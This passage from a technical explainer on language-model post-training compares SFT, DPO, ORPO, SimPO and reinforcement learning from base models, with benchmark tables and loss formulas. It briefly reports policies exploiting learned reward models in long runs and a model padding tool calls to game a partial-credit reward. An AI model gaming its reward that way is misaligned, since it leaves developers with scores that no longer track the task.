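| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did better only on first turns with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. Some of its success came from the settings for generating text. The base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with those settings and no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

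Second-turn scores were poor partly because the examples in the prompt contained only one turn. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained model's 7.73. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of high-quality examples either in the prompt or for SFT, first-turn scores were almost identical, but SFT was clearly better on the second turn.

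### Reasoning and new knowledge

Chat comparisons are a weak test of whether an answer is correct. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. The tasks were GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, and SubQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. GPT-4o also compared the two models' answers, using the instructions the LIMA researchers gave their judges.

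| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved less than a third as many problems as the other model. A high win rate in chat is therefore poor evidence that SFT on a small general dataset has brought out all of a model's abilities.

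Some of the accuracy gap may come from formatting, since the task examples also taught the model how the benchmark sets out its solutions. But formatting cannot explain the gains from larger task datasets, because formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full GSM8K training set of 7,500. Across several model families, accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples, without the early plateau the hypothesis predicts.

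Raghavendra and colleagues also collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. A model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions was better than the base model at learning facts about these events and using them in its answers. Post-training can therefore affect how well a model learns new facts, as well as how it presents what it already knows.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of the dispute comes from vague terms. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

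$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, extra weights, or a few compressed training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before answering. In these terms, LIMA and URIAL are two ways of writing a short program, and the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs can do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

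There is good evidence for this version. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. One of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. However, even a short program may take a lot of data and computing to find, and these lengths don't include that work.

Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. It also let them get good performance with much shorter programs. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training examples, which could account for part of the effect.

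These results support a limited form of the hypothesis. A small SFT dataset can teach a strong base model the style of an assistant, but the model often reasons much worse than it could with more post-training.

### What imitation cannot learn from

SFT trains a model to copy the responses it is given, so those responses must be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models roughly as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, on the remaining data. SFT on the preferred response in each remaining pair lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

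In a simpler test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer before this training. After SFT on answers with three sections, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1. SFT moved the model towards the number of sections in the examples, whereas DPO trained it to favour more sections and carried it far past the three in the preferred answers.

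Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model, using a 3-billion-parameter model to write the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the rejected ones. The resulting model matched the original on 11 benchmarks, although no large model wrote or judged the pairs. Training still started from *Tülu 3*'s SFT checkpoint, which had learned from stronger models.

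Rejected responses can therefore be useful even when the chosen ones are mediocre. A developer who skips preference training loses the information in the rejected responses, unless the SFT run can use it too.

### ORPO's combined loss

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), short for odds ratio preference optimization, combines the two kinds of training by adding a small preference term to the SFT loss. The term addresses a weakness of SFT on chosen responses. When Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen half of a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses became more likely too. Both kinds of response are assistant-style answers to the same prompts, and nothing in the SFT loss makes the worse ones less likely.

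ORPO uses the same length-adjusted probability $\bar\pi_\theta$ as N-DPO, and computes from it the odds of a response:

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

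The first term is ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. The weight of the second term, $\lambda$, was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. The table gives an example with invented probabilities and $\lambda=0.1$.

| | $\bar\pi$ chosen | $\bar\pi$ rejected | SFT term | Odds term before weighting | Total loss |
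|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Only the rejected response falls | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Only the chosen response rises | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Both fall | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.22 |

The last row is an example of likelihood displacement, which can lower DPO's loss. In ORPO, it raises the total loss because the SFT term grows by more than the weighted odds term shrinks.

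The SFT term also lets ORPO work without a reference model. DPO needs one because its loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. ORPO has no such penalty and compares the current model's odds for the two responses. Its SFT term limits drift by keeping the policy close to the chosen responses, which partly replaces the reference model, but it does not protect abilities that the dataset does not cover.

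Hong and colleagues used the odds ratio instead of the probability ratio because it changes more for the same change in probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, the probability ratio is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.5. The model can therefore lower the loss without pushing the rejected response down as far. This matters early in training, when a base model is still learning to answer and strongly suppressing whole responses could damage its writing.

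For each pair, ORPO needs two forward passes (runs of the model over a text), while DPO needs four, two of them through the reference model. Both methods also need backward passes through the policy to work out the updates, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. By this count, ORPO uses about a quarter less computation than DPO, and it also avoids the earlier SFT run.

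### ORPO's results

Mistral-7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, and 12.20% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr β, which used SFT and then DPO on the same base model, scored 10.99%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so ORPO's single stage appears to have roughly matched SFT followed by DPO.

The gap was larger with the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, where ORPO scored 6.35% and SFT followed by DPO scored 0.78%. That comparison is less convincing, because the two-stage runs may have been poorly tuned. Similar runs on Llama-2-7B produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. In tests with smaller models, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues trained no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

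*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also reports that ORPO seems to depend less on an SFT starting point, while DPO without one often does no better than SFT alone. But ORPO was the slowest method per epoch in those experiments, even though it uses fewer forward passes.

ORPO has a further drawback when the chosen responses are weak. Its SFT term trains the model to imitate them, so on pairs like those of Geng and colleagues, that term would probably make a strong model worse while the odds term improved it.

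### Dropping the reference model or the SFT stage

SimPO (simple preference optimization) also works without a reference model, but it has no SFT term. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO's loss trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, with a target gap of at least $\gamma/\beta$. Dividing by length counters DPO's bias towards long responses. But the loss depends only on the gap, so both probabilities can fall, and it doesn't directly train the model to produce the chosen response. SimPO therefore normally follows a separate SFT stage. It uses less memory and fewer forward passes than DPO, but doesn't remove a training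 stage.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) merges the stages but keeps the reference model. It adds a lightly weighted DPO loss to the SFT loss in every update, which requires a frozen copy of the model and two streams of data.

| Method | Separate SFT stage | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | yes | yes |
| SFT, then SimPO | yes | no |
| SFT and DPO losses in one run | no | yes |
| ORPO | no | no |

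### Forgetting between stages

Besides saving a run, joint training may prevent the second stage from undoing the first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied models that have to do well on both losses, with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

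If different weights minimise the two losses, a second stage that trains on only one loss moves the model away from the best compromise. Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets the model falls short of that compromise however long both stages run. Their proof uses a simplified model and specially constructed data, so it shows that such forgetting can happen but not how often. It also assumes that DPO comes before SFT, the reverse of the usual order, which fits a developer fine-tuning a finished assistant for a new task better than one training a base model.

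They compared sequential training with three joint methods. "Mix" computes both losses at every update. ALRIGHT picks one of the two at random at each update, with a fixed probability, and so optimises the same weighted sum on average. MAXRIGHT picks whichever loss is currently further from its best value, after weighting. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B at three weightings of the two losses. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in a preference dataset, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

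| Training | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57–66% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Mix | 82–88% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86–88% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 84–87% | 72.4–74.2% |

Joint training gave much better win rates with little change in knowledge. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods took hardly any longer because they computed only one loss for most updates. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The gap could differ if every weight were trained.

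Some pipelines still use separate stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training the 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then offline DPO, then a round of online DPO. Merging stages would be harder in such a pipeline because online DPO needs responses from a policy already trained in the earlier stages.

### OXRL's comparison of 51 algorithms

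Papers that propose a new loss usually test it with their own models, data and settings. To make comparison easier, Li implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one framework, OXRL, and completed about 240 training runs. The main experiments used eight algorithms and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct, all trained on GSM8K problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for some of the methods; SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

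| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

The ranking of the offline methods reversed between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. SFT went from best to worst, and SimPO from worst to best. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, unlike the main runs with smaller models. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the reversal to scale.

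Answer format explains much of SimPO's lead over SFT on GSM8K. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected layout, while flexible scoring extracts a number from anywhere in the response. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% on the strict measure and 62.9% on the flexible one. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its flexible score, while SFT's was 3.9 points below. SimPO's lead was more than nine points on strict scoring but less than one point on flexible scoring, where it scored about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%.

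SimPO's settings may also have limited its performance in the smaller models. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, which set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. To reach it, the chosen response's tokens would have to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. Few pairs could come near that target, so the loss would keep pushing hard to widen the gap even on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

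In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but neither it nor any other variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse.

The experiment gives a developer little reason to expect a large gain from replacing DPO with a newer loss, but it cannot rule out gains of a few points. With five runs per method, even ORPO's lead of four points was not statistically significant. For 12 of the 20 methods, a software bug also made all five runs end with identical training losses, so those runs were not independent repeats. Li later fixed the bug and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, where the ranking held.

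Training on grade-school math problems mostly changed performance on that kind of problem, and the methods scored almost the same on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, but only 0.5 points on MATH, which has harder problems. The trained models' scores also spanned about 0.5 points on three general reasoning benchmarks.

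SFT and the preference methods also used different data. SFT trained the models on the dataset's own solutions, while the preference pairs came from the models' attempts. The starting model at 7 billion parameters already solved three-quarters of the problems, so SFT's small gain at that size may be due to the solutions it used.

OXRL compares losses for further training on a narrow task, and every run began from an Instruct checkpoint that Alibaba had already post-trained. The results therefore do not show that ORPO can replace SFT on a base model, despite ORPO's high average, or that a developer can stop after SFT, despite SFT's strong results in the smaller models. To find out whether a stage is unnecessary, a developer would have to start from the base model and run the pipeline with and without that stage.

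## Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with checked answers. It did very well at competition mathematics. Other researchers have since skipped SFT successfully in mathematics, but most attempts with models that call tools have failed. Much of the difference comes from how often the starting model already succeeds at the task.

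### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of SFT

DeepSeek hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might limit what a model explores (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The developers therefore trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO alone. A fixed prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

Two rules, weighted equally, determined the reward. One checked the answer by comparing it with a known result or running test cases on a program, and the other checked that the response used the tags. Neither rule scored the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because policies tend to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

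Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates. The KL penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Both choices allowed the policy to move far from the base model.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped after 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain depended on allowing longer responses.

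R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and at general questions, which its rewards did not cover. For the released assistant, DeepSeek-R1, the developers brought SFT back in two places:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
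3. SFT on the model's own best responses mixed with data for other tasks, about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the results easier to read. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates because the policy began to exploit them in longer runs.

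R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics test, according to Nature Asia (2025), 1.9 points more than R1-Zero. R1 also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so even this small gain may not come from SFT. DeepSeek restored SFT mainly to make the model's output readable and to make the model useful beyond reasoning problems, though R1 still occasionally mixed languages.

### Abilities already present in the base model

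DeepSeek-V3-Base solved AIME problems in about one attempt in six before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the model also already wrote passages in which it reconsidered its work. DeepSeek had presented a passage of this kind as an "aha moment" that emerged during training. Reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent and more useful. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with their own version of the recipe, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

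In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, on 17,000 mathematics problems without SFT. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token. The model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 6.5% to 25.8%.

Its score on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU knowledge test, also rose from 65.1% to 79.0%. The model probably learned to reason before answering and to finish with a clear answer, which let it use knowledge it already had. The training problems were mathematics questions with whole-number answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught it law or history.

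### Why the starting success rate matters

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts includes at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per prompt, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Responses generated per such group |
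|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing about the task from more than 99% of the groups. Larger groups would help but require much more compute. Raising the chance that a group contains a success from 0.8% to 57% would take about 840 attempts per prompt.

R1-Zero started in a much better position. If its training questions had been as hard as AIME problems, and all equally hard, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would have included at least one correct one at the start of training.

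An average success rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model solves one in ten problems on every attempt and never solves the others. Its average is 10%, but every group of attempts is either all right or all wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal. The useful measure is the number of problems the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 updates. Starting with an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty fixed this without changing the algorithm. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model attempted each competition problem eight times, and about 70% of the updates had no gradient. Verma nearly stopped that run before noticing that the model was still learning from the remaining updates.

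A low success rate is more likely when a task requires tools, because the model has to format several calls correctly in a row. Suppose a task needs five tool calls and the model writes a valid call 30% of the time. All five will be valid in only 0.24% of attempts, even before counting mistakes in reasoning. If SFT raises the rate of valid calls to 95%, all five will be valid in 77% of attempts.

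### Skipping SFT in tool use and search

*ACLArena* shows this difference between tasks using a single base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of four tasks. They used reinforcement learning alone for two tasks and ran SFT before it for the two that involve tools.

| Task and benchmark | SFT first | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | no | 6.5 | 25.8 |
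| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | no | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| Answering questions by search (Natural Questions) | yes | 13.3 | 49.9 |
| Customer service for a shop (τ³-Bench retail) | yes | 3.5 | 33.2 |

When Wang and colleagues trained the model on the search task without SFT, it made more format errors as training went on, and more of its responses hit the length limit. Direct training worked for instruction following, but the copy trained only on that task fell from 6.5% to zero on AIME 2026.

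Several teams met similar failures in other kinds of tool use. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026) trained a model to find unusual events in video, and without SFT the model hardly ever called the tool that extracts a clip. *ParaVT* (2026), also about video, describes trial runs in which the program could not read the model's tool calls, so GRPO had no learning signal. That model was an Instruct version, so even a post-trained model may fail to produce the format a new task needs.

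In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), a model had to pass parts of a task to other models and tools. Most of its early calls failed, and the model drifted during training towards answering directly instead. Reinforcement learning can easily cause this drift because a direct answer is sometimes right and earns a reward, while a malformed call earns nothing. The policy therefore learns to avoid calls before it has learned to make them correctly.

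In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained a model to build and use a database. The model turned documents into short facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value, then looked up those facts to answer questions. Without SFT, the reward and the number of lookups collapsed, and the model answered from its own memory instead. Prompts written for the task and an extra reward for correct formatting did not prevent this.

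But Noonan and colleagues also trained a search model successfully without SFT. Their baseline was Search-R1, an existing method in which the model searches ordinary text. At first the model often wrote long reasoning and never searched. It learned well after they added one worked example to the prompt. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 49.0% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for the database method with SFT.

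One example was probably enough because the search tool used a call format built into the Qwen3 models, whereas the database lookups used new special tokens. The built-in format also suggests that the models were Alibaba's post-trained versions, although Noonan and colleagues call them base models. If they were post-trained, Search-R1 skipped only the SFT for this task.

### Four training sequences for chemistry tools

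A model that can already call tools allows a more even comparison. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer chemistry questions with tools such as compound databases and property calculators. Each question needed two to six calls, and later calls often used the results of earlier ones. SFT used 1,394 correct sequences of calls. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for 100 updates, with a reward for choosing the right tools and inputs.

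In the table, "Tools" is each model's F1 score for tool choice, which combines precision (the share of its calls that were correct) with recall (the share of necessary calls that it made). "Answers" is the percentage of 200 test questions for which GPT-4o-mini judged the model's final answer correct.

| Starting model | No training | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
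|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: tools | 85.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 95.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: answers | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: tools | 51.3 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: answers | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B: tools | 80.2 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-4B: answers | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone on both measures for all three models. It also had higher F1 scores for tool inputs and tool results. Reinforcement learning alone did better only on some measures of precision. It made fewer unnecessary tool calls but missed more of the necessary ones, especially with Qwen3-4B.

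Dariani and colleagues attribute the gap in tool choice to how much information the model gets from each method. Both use the same correct sequences, but SFT shows the model every token, while reinforcement learning gives it one number for each attempt.

The comparison of answers is less fair to reinforcement learning, because the SFT examples ended with a complete written answer while the reward depended only on the tool calls. This may also be why reinforcement learning after SFT lowered Llama's share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0% even as its tool choice improved. With 200 test questions, SFT's lead of 5.5 to 8.5 points in answers is 11 to 17 questions. A lead of that size on one model would be weak evidence, but the ranking was the same for all three models.

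Reinforcement learning alone raised Llama's tool-choice score from 51.3 to 94.5 without collapsing. The starting models could already write some valid calls, and the reward gave partial credit, so attempts in a group could earn different rewards even when none was fully correct. But the result depended on the reward. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5 for making the necessary calls without penalising extra ones, it averaged 18 calls per question, although only about three were needed. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer.

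### How much SFT is enough

If SFT is needed only to make some attempts succeed, a short run should be enough. Noonan and colleagues tested this by starting reinforcement learning from different points in their SFT run, which made three passes over 6,000 examples. A checkpoint taken after about 2,400 examples began with lower scores than later checkpoints but eventually reached a similar level, so most of the SFT run was unnecessary for the final result.

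For simpler tasks even fewer examples may be enough. Verma recommends SFT on a few hundred worked solutions if a model's mathematics answers are too badly formatted for a program to check, and skipping SFT otherwise. This is one practitioner's advice, and Verma used the short SFT run partly to find faults in the data and code before starting a more expensive stage.

The content of SFT examples can matter more than their number. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems by running code. They grouped the SFT examples by how often each one used the code tool, ran SFT separately on each group, and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

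| SFT examples | Number of examples | Rank after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine tool calls each | 4,000 | 1 |
| All examples | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most five tool calls each | 37,000 | 3 |
| At most one tool call each | 22,000 | 4 |

SFT on two public datasets, in which most examples had only one or two calls, gave no better results than skipping it. After training on short examples, the model tended to reason at length and use code only for a quick check at the end.

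SFT also lowered the score of Zhang and colleagues' model, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its starting point. The starting model, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools. With tools, it scored 54.6% after SFT and 85.0% after reinforcement learning. A developer who judged SFT by the score immediately after it would have dropped that stage.

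More tool use in the SFT examples does not always help. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three SFT datasets with low, medium and high levels of tool use. After the same reinforcement learning, all three models reached similar accuracy with tools. The model trained on the least tool use did about equally well with and without tools, while the other two did better without them. Including many tool calls in the training examples is therefore useful only if the calls help solve the problem.

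Sometimes SFT makes training more reliable without improving the final result. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), search models with and without SFT ended with similar accuracy, but some runs without SFT suddenly began to produce garbled commands that the search program could not execute. This never happened after SFT. A developer who can afford to restart a failed run might accept that risk, but on a large model a single failure could cost far more than a short SFT stage.

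SFT can also focus on problems where reinforcement learning cannot help. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. For questions on which all of the model's attempts failed, a teacher model wrote solutions with the help of extra information. SFT used the teacher's solutions that gave the right result when run, along with the model's own solutions to easier questions. This raises $p$ in the earlier calculation for questions where it is close to zero.

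### Mid-training as a hidden SFT stage

Some base models have already learned from worked solutions before post-training begins. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math without an SFT stage, but Alibaba had already continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of mathematical text, including solutions written by an earlier post-trained Qwen model.

Mid-training on reasoning traces has much the same effect as SFT, because both train the model on worked solutions with nearly the same loss. Mid-training usually mixes the solutions with other text and uses far more data, which affects how strongly the model learns to act as an assistant, but either method can raise the model's success rate before reinforcement learning starts.

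This may also help explain why direct reinforcement learning works better for mathematics than for tool use. Books, websites and mid-training data contain many worked solutions to mathematics problems but few examples of the exact format that a new search program or video tool requires, so the model has to learn that format elsewhere.

A developer could measure how much mid-training replaces SFT by mid-training two copies of one pretrained model, one with reasoning traces and one without, then running the same reinforcement learning on both. Deciding only whether to skip SFT takes much less compute. Before training, the developer can sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and count the prompts that produce both successes and failures.

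## Combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage

When a model almost never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has almost no successful attempts to learn from. A developer can run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions first, or mix those solutions into the reinforcement learning run and eliminate a stage. Several papers from 2025 reported that merged runs beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning at competition mathematics. But software bugs or poor settings had weakened many of the SFT runs in those comparisons. After researchers fixed these problems, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored higher in mathematics than all five merged methods in the new comparison.

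### Why the two losses can be added

SFT and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights in the direction that makes a response more likely, which is the gradient of its log-probability. They differ in who wrote the response and how much it counts:

$$\text{SFT: }\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{RL: }\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

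SFT trains on demonstrations (example solutions, often written by a stronger model) and gives each one full weight. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses, and each response's advantage sets its weight, which can be negative. In *Q&A 3*, part of an online course on post-training, Lambert calls SFT the "all-positive" special case of this update. SFT cannot make a bad response less likely, and it cannot correct the model's own mistakes because the training data does not include the model's own text.

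Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, derive both updates from one objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. The gradient of the first term is the reinforcement learning update, and the gradient of the second is $\mu$ times the SFT update. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two can share one loss without intrinsic conflict. The derivation does not prove this, because any two losses can be added, even if they conflict. Unless the demonstrations are the best possible responses, the best policy for the sum is a compromise between earning reward and resembling the demonstrations.

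### What enters each update

The merged methods differ in when a demonstration enters the training.

| Method | What the model trains on for one problem |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | Seven of its own responses and one demonstration |
| ReLIFT | Eight of its own responses, plus a demonstration in a later update if all eight were wrong |
| SRFT | Its own responses and a demonstration |
| HPT | Its own responses, or a demonstration if too few of them were correct |
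| Prefix-RFT | Responses that start with the opening of a demonstration and continue in the model's own words |

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds a solution by DeepSeek-R1 to the GRPO group. LUFFY omits the division by the standard deviation, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all seven of the model's own responses are wrong, DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.125. If six of the seven are right, the advantage of DeepSeek-R1's solution falls to 0.125. The model therefore imitates most on the problems it cannot solve, and it still gets a training signal when all its own responses are wrong.

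The weight of each token in the demonstration caused a difficulty. GRPO normally divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that wrote it. Yan and colleagues set the second probability to 1, partly because DeepSeek-R1 splits text into different tokens. The weight on the log-probability gradient is then the token's current probability $\pi$, so the model learns least from the tokens it finds most surprising. In their tests, this version improved quickly but ended level with ordinary reinforcement learning. LUFFY therefore replaces $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+\gamma)$, which changes the weight to $\gamma\pi/(\pi+\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, and before multiplying by the advantage, the weights are:

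| Token's current probability | SFT | LUFFY without the correction | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

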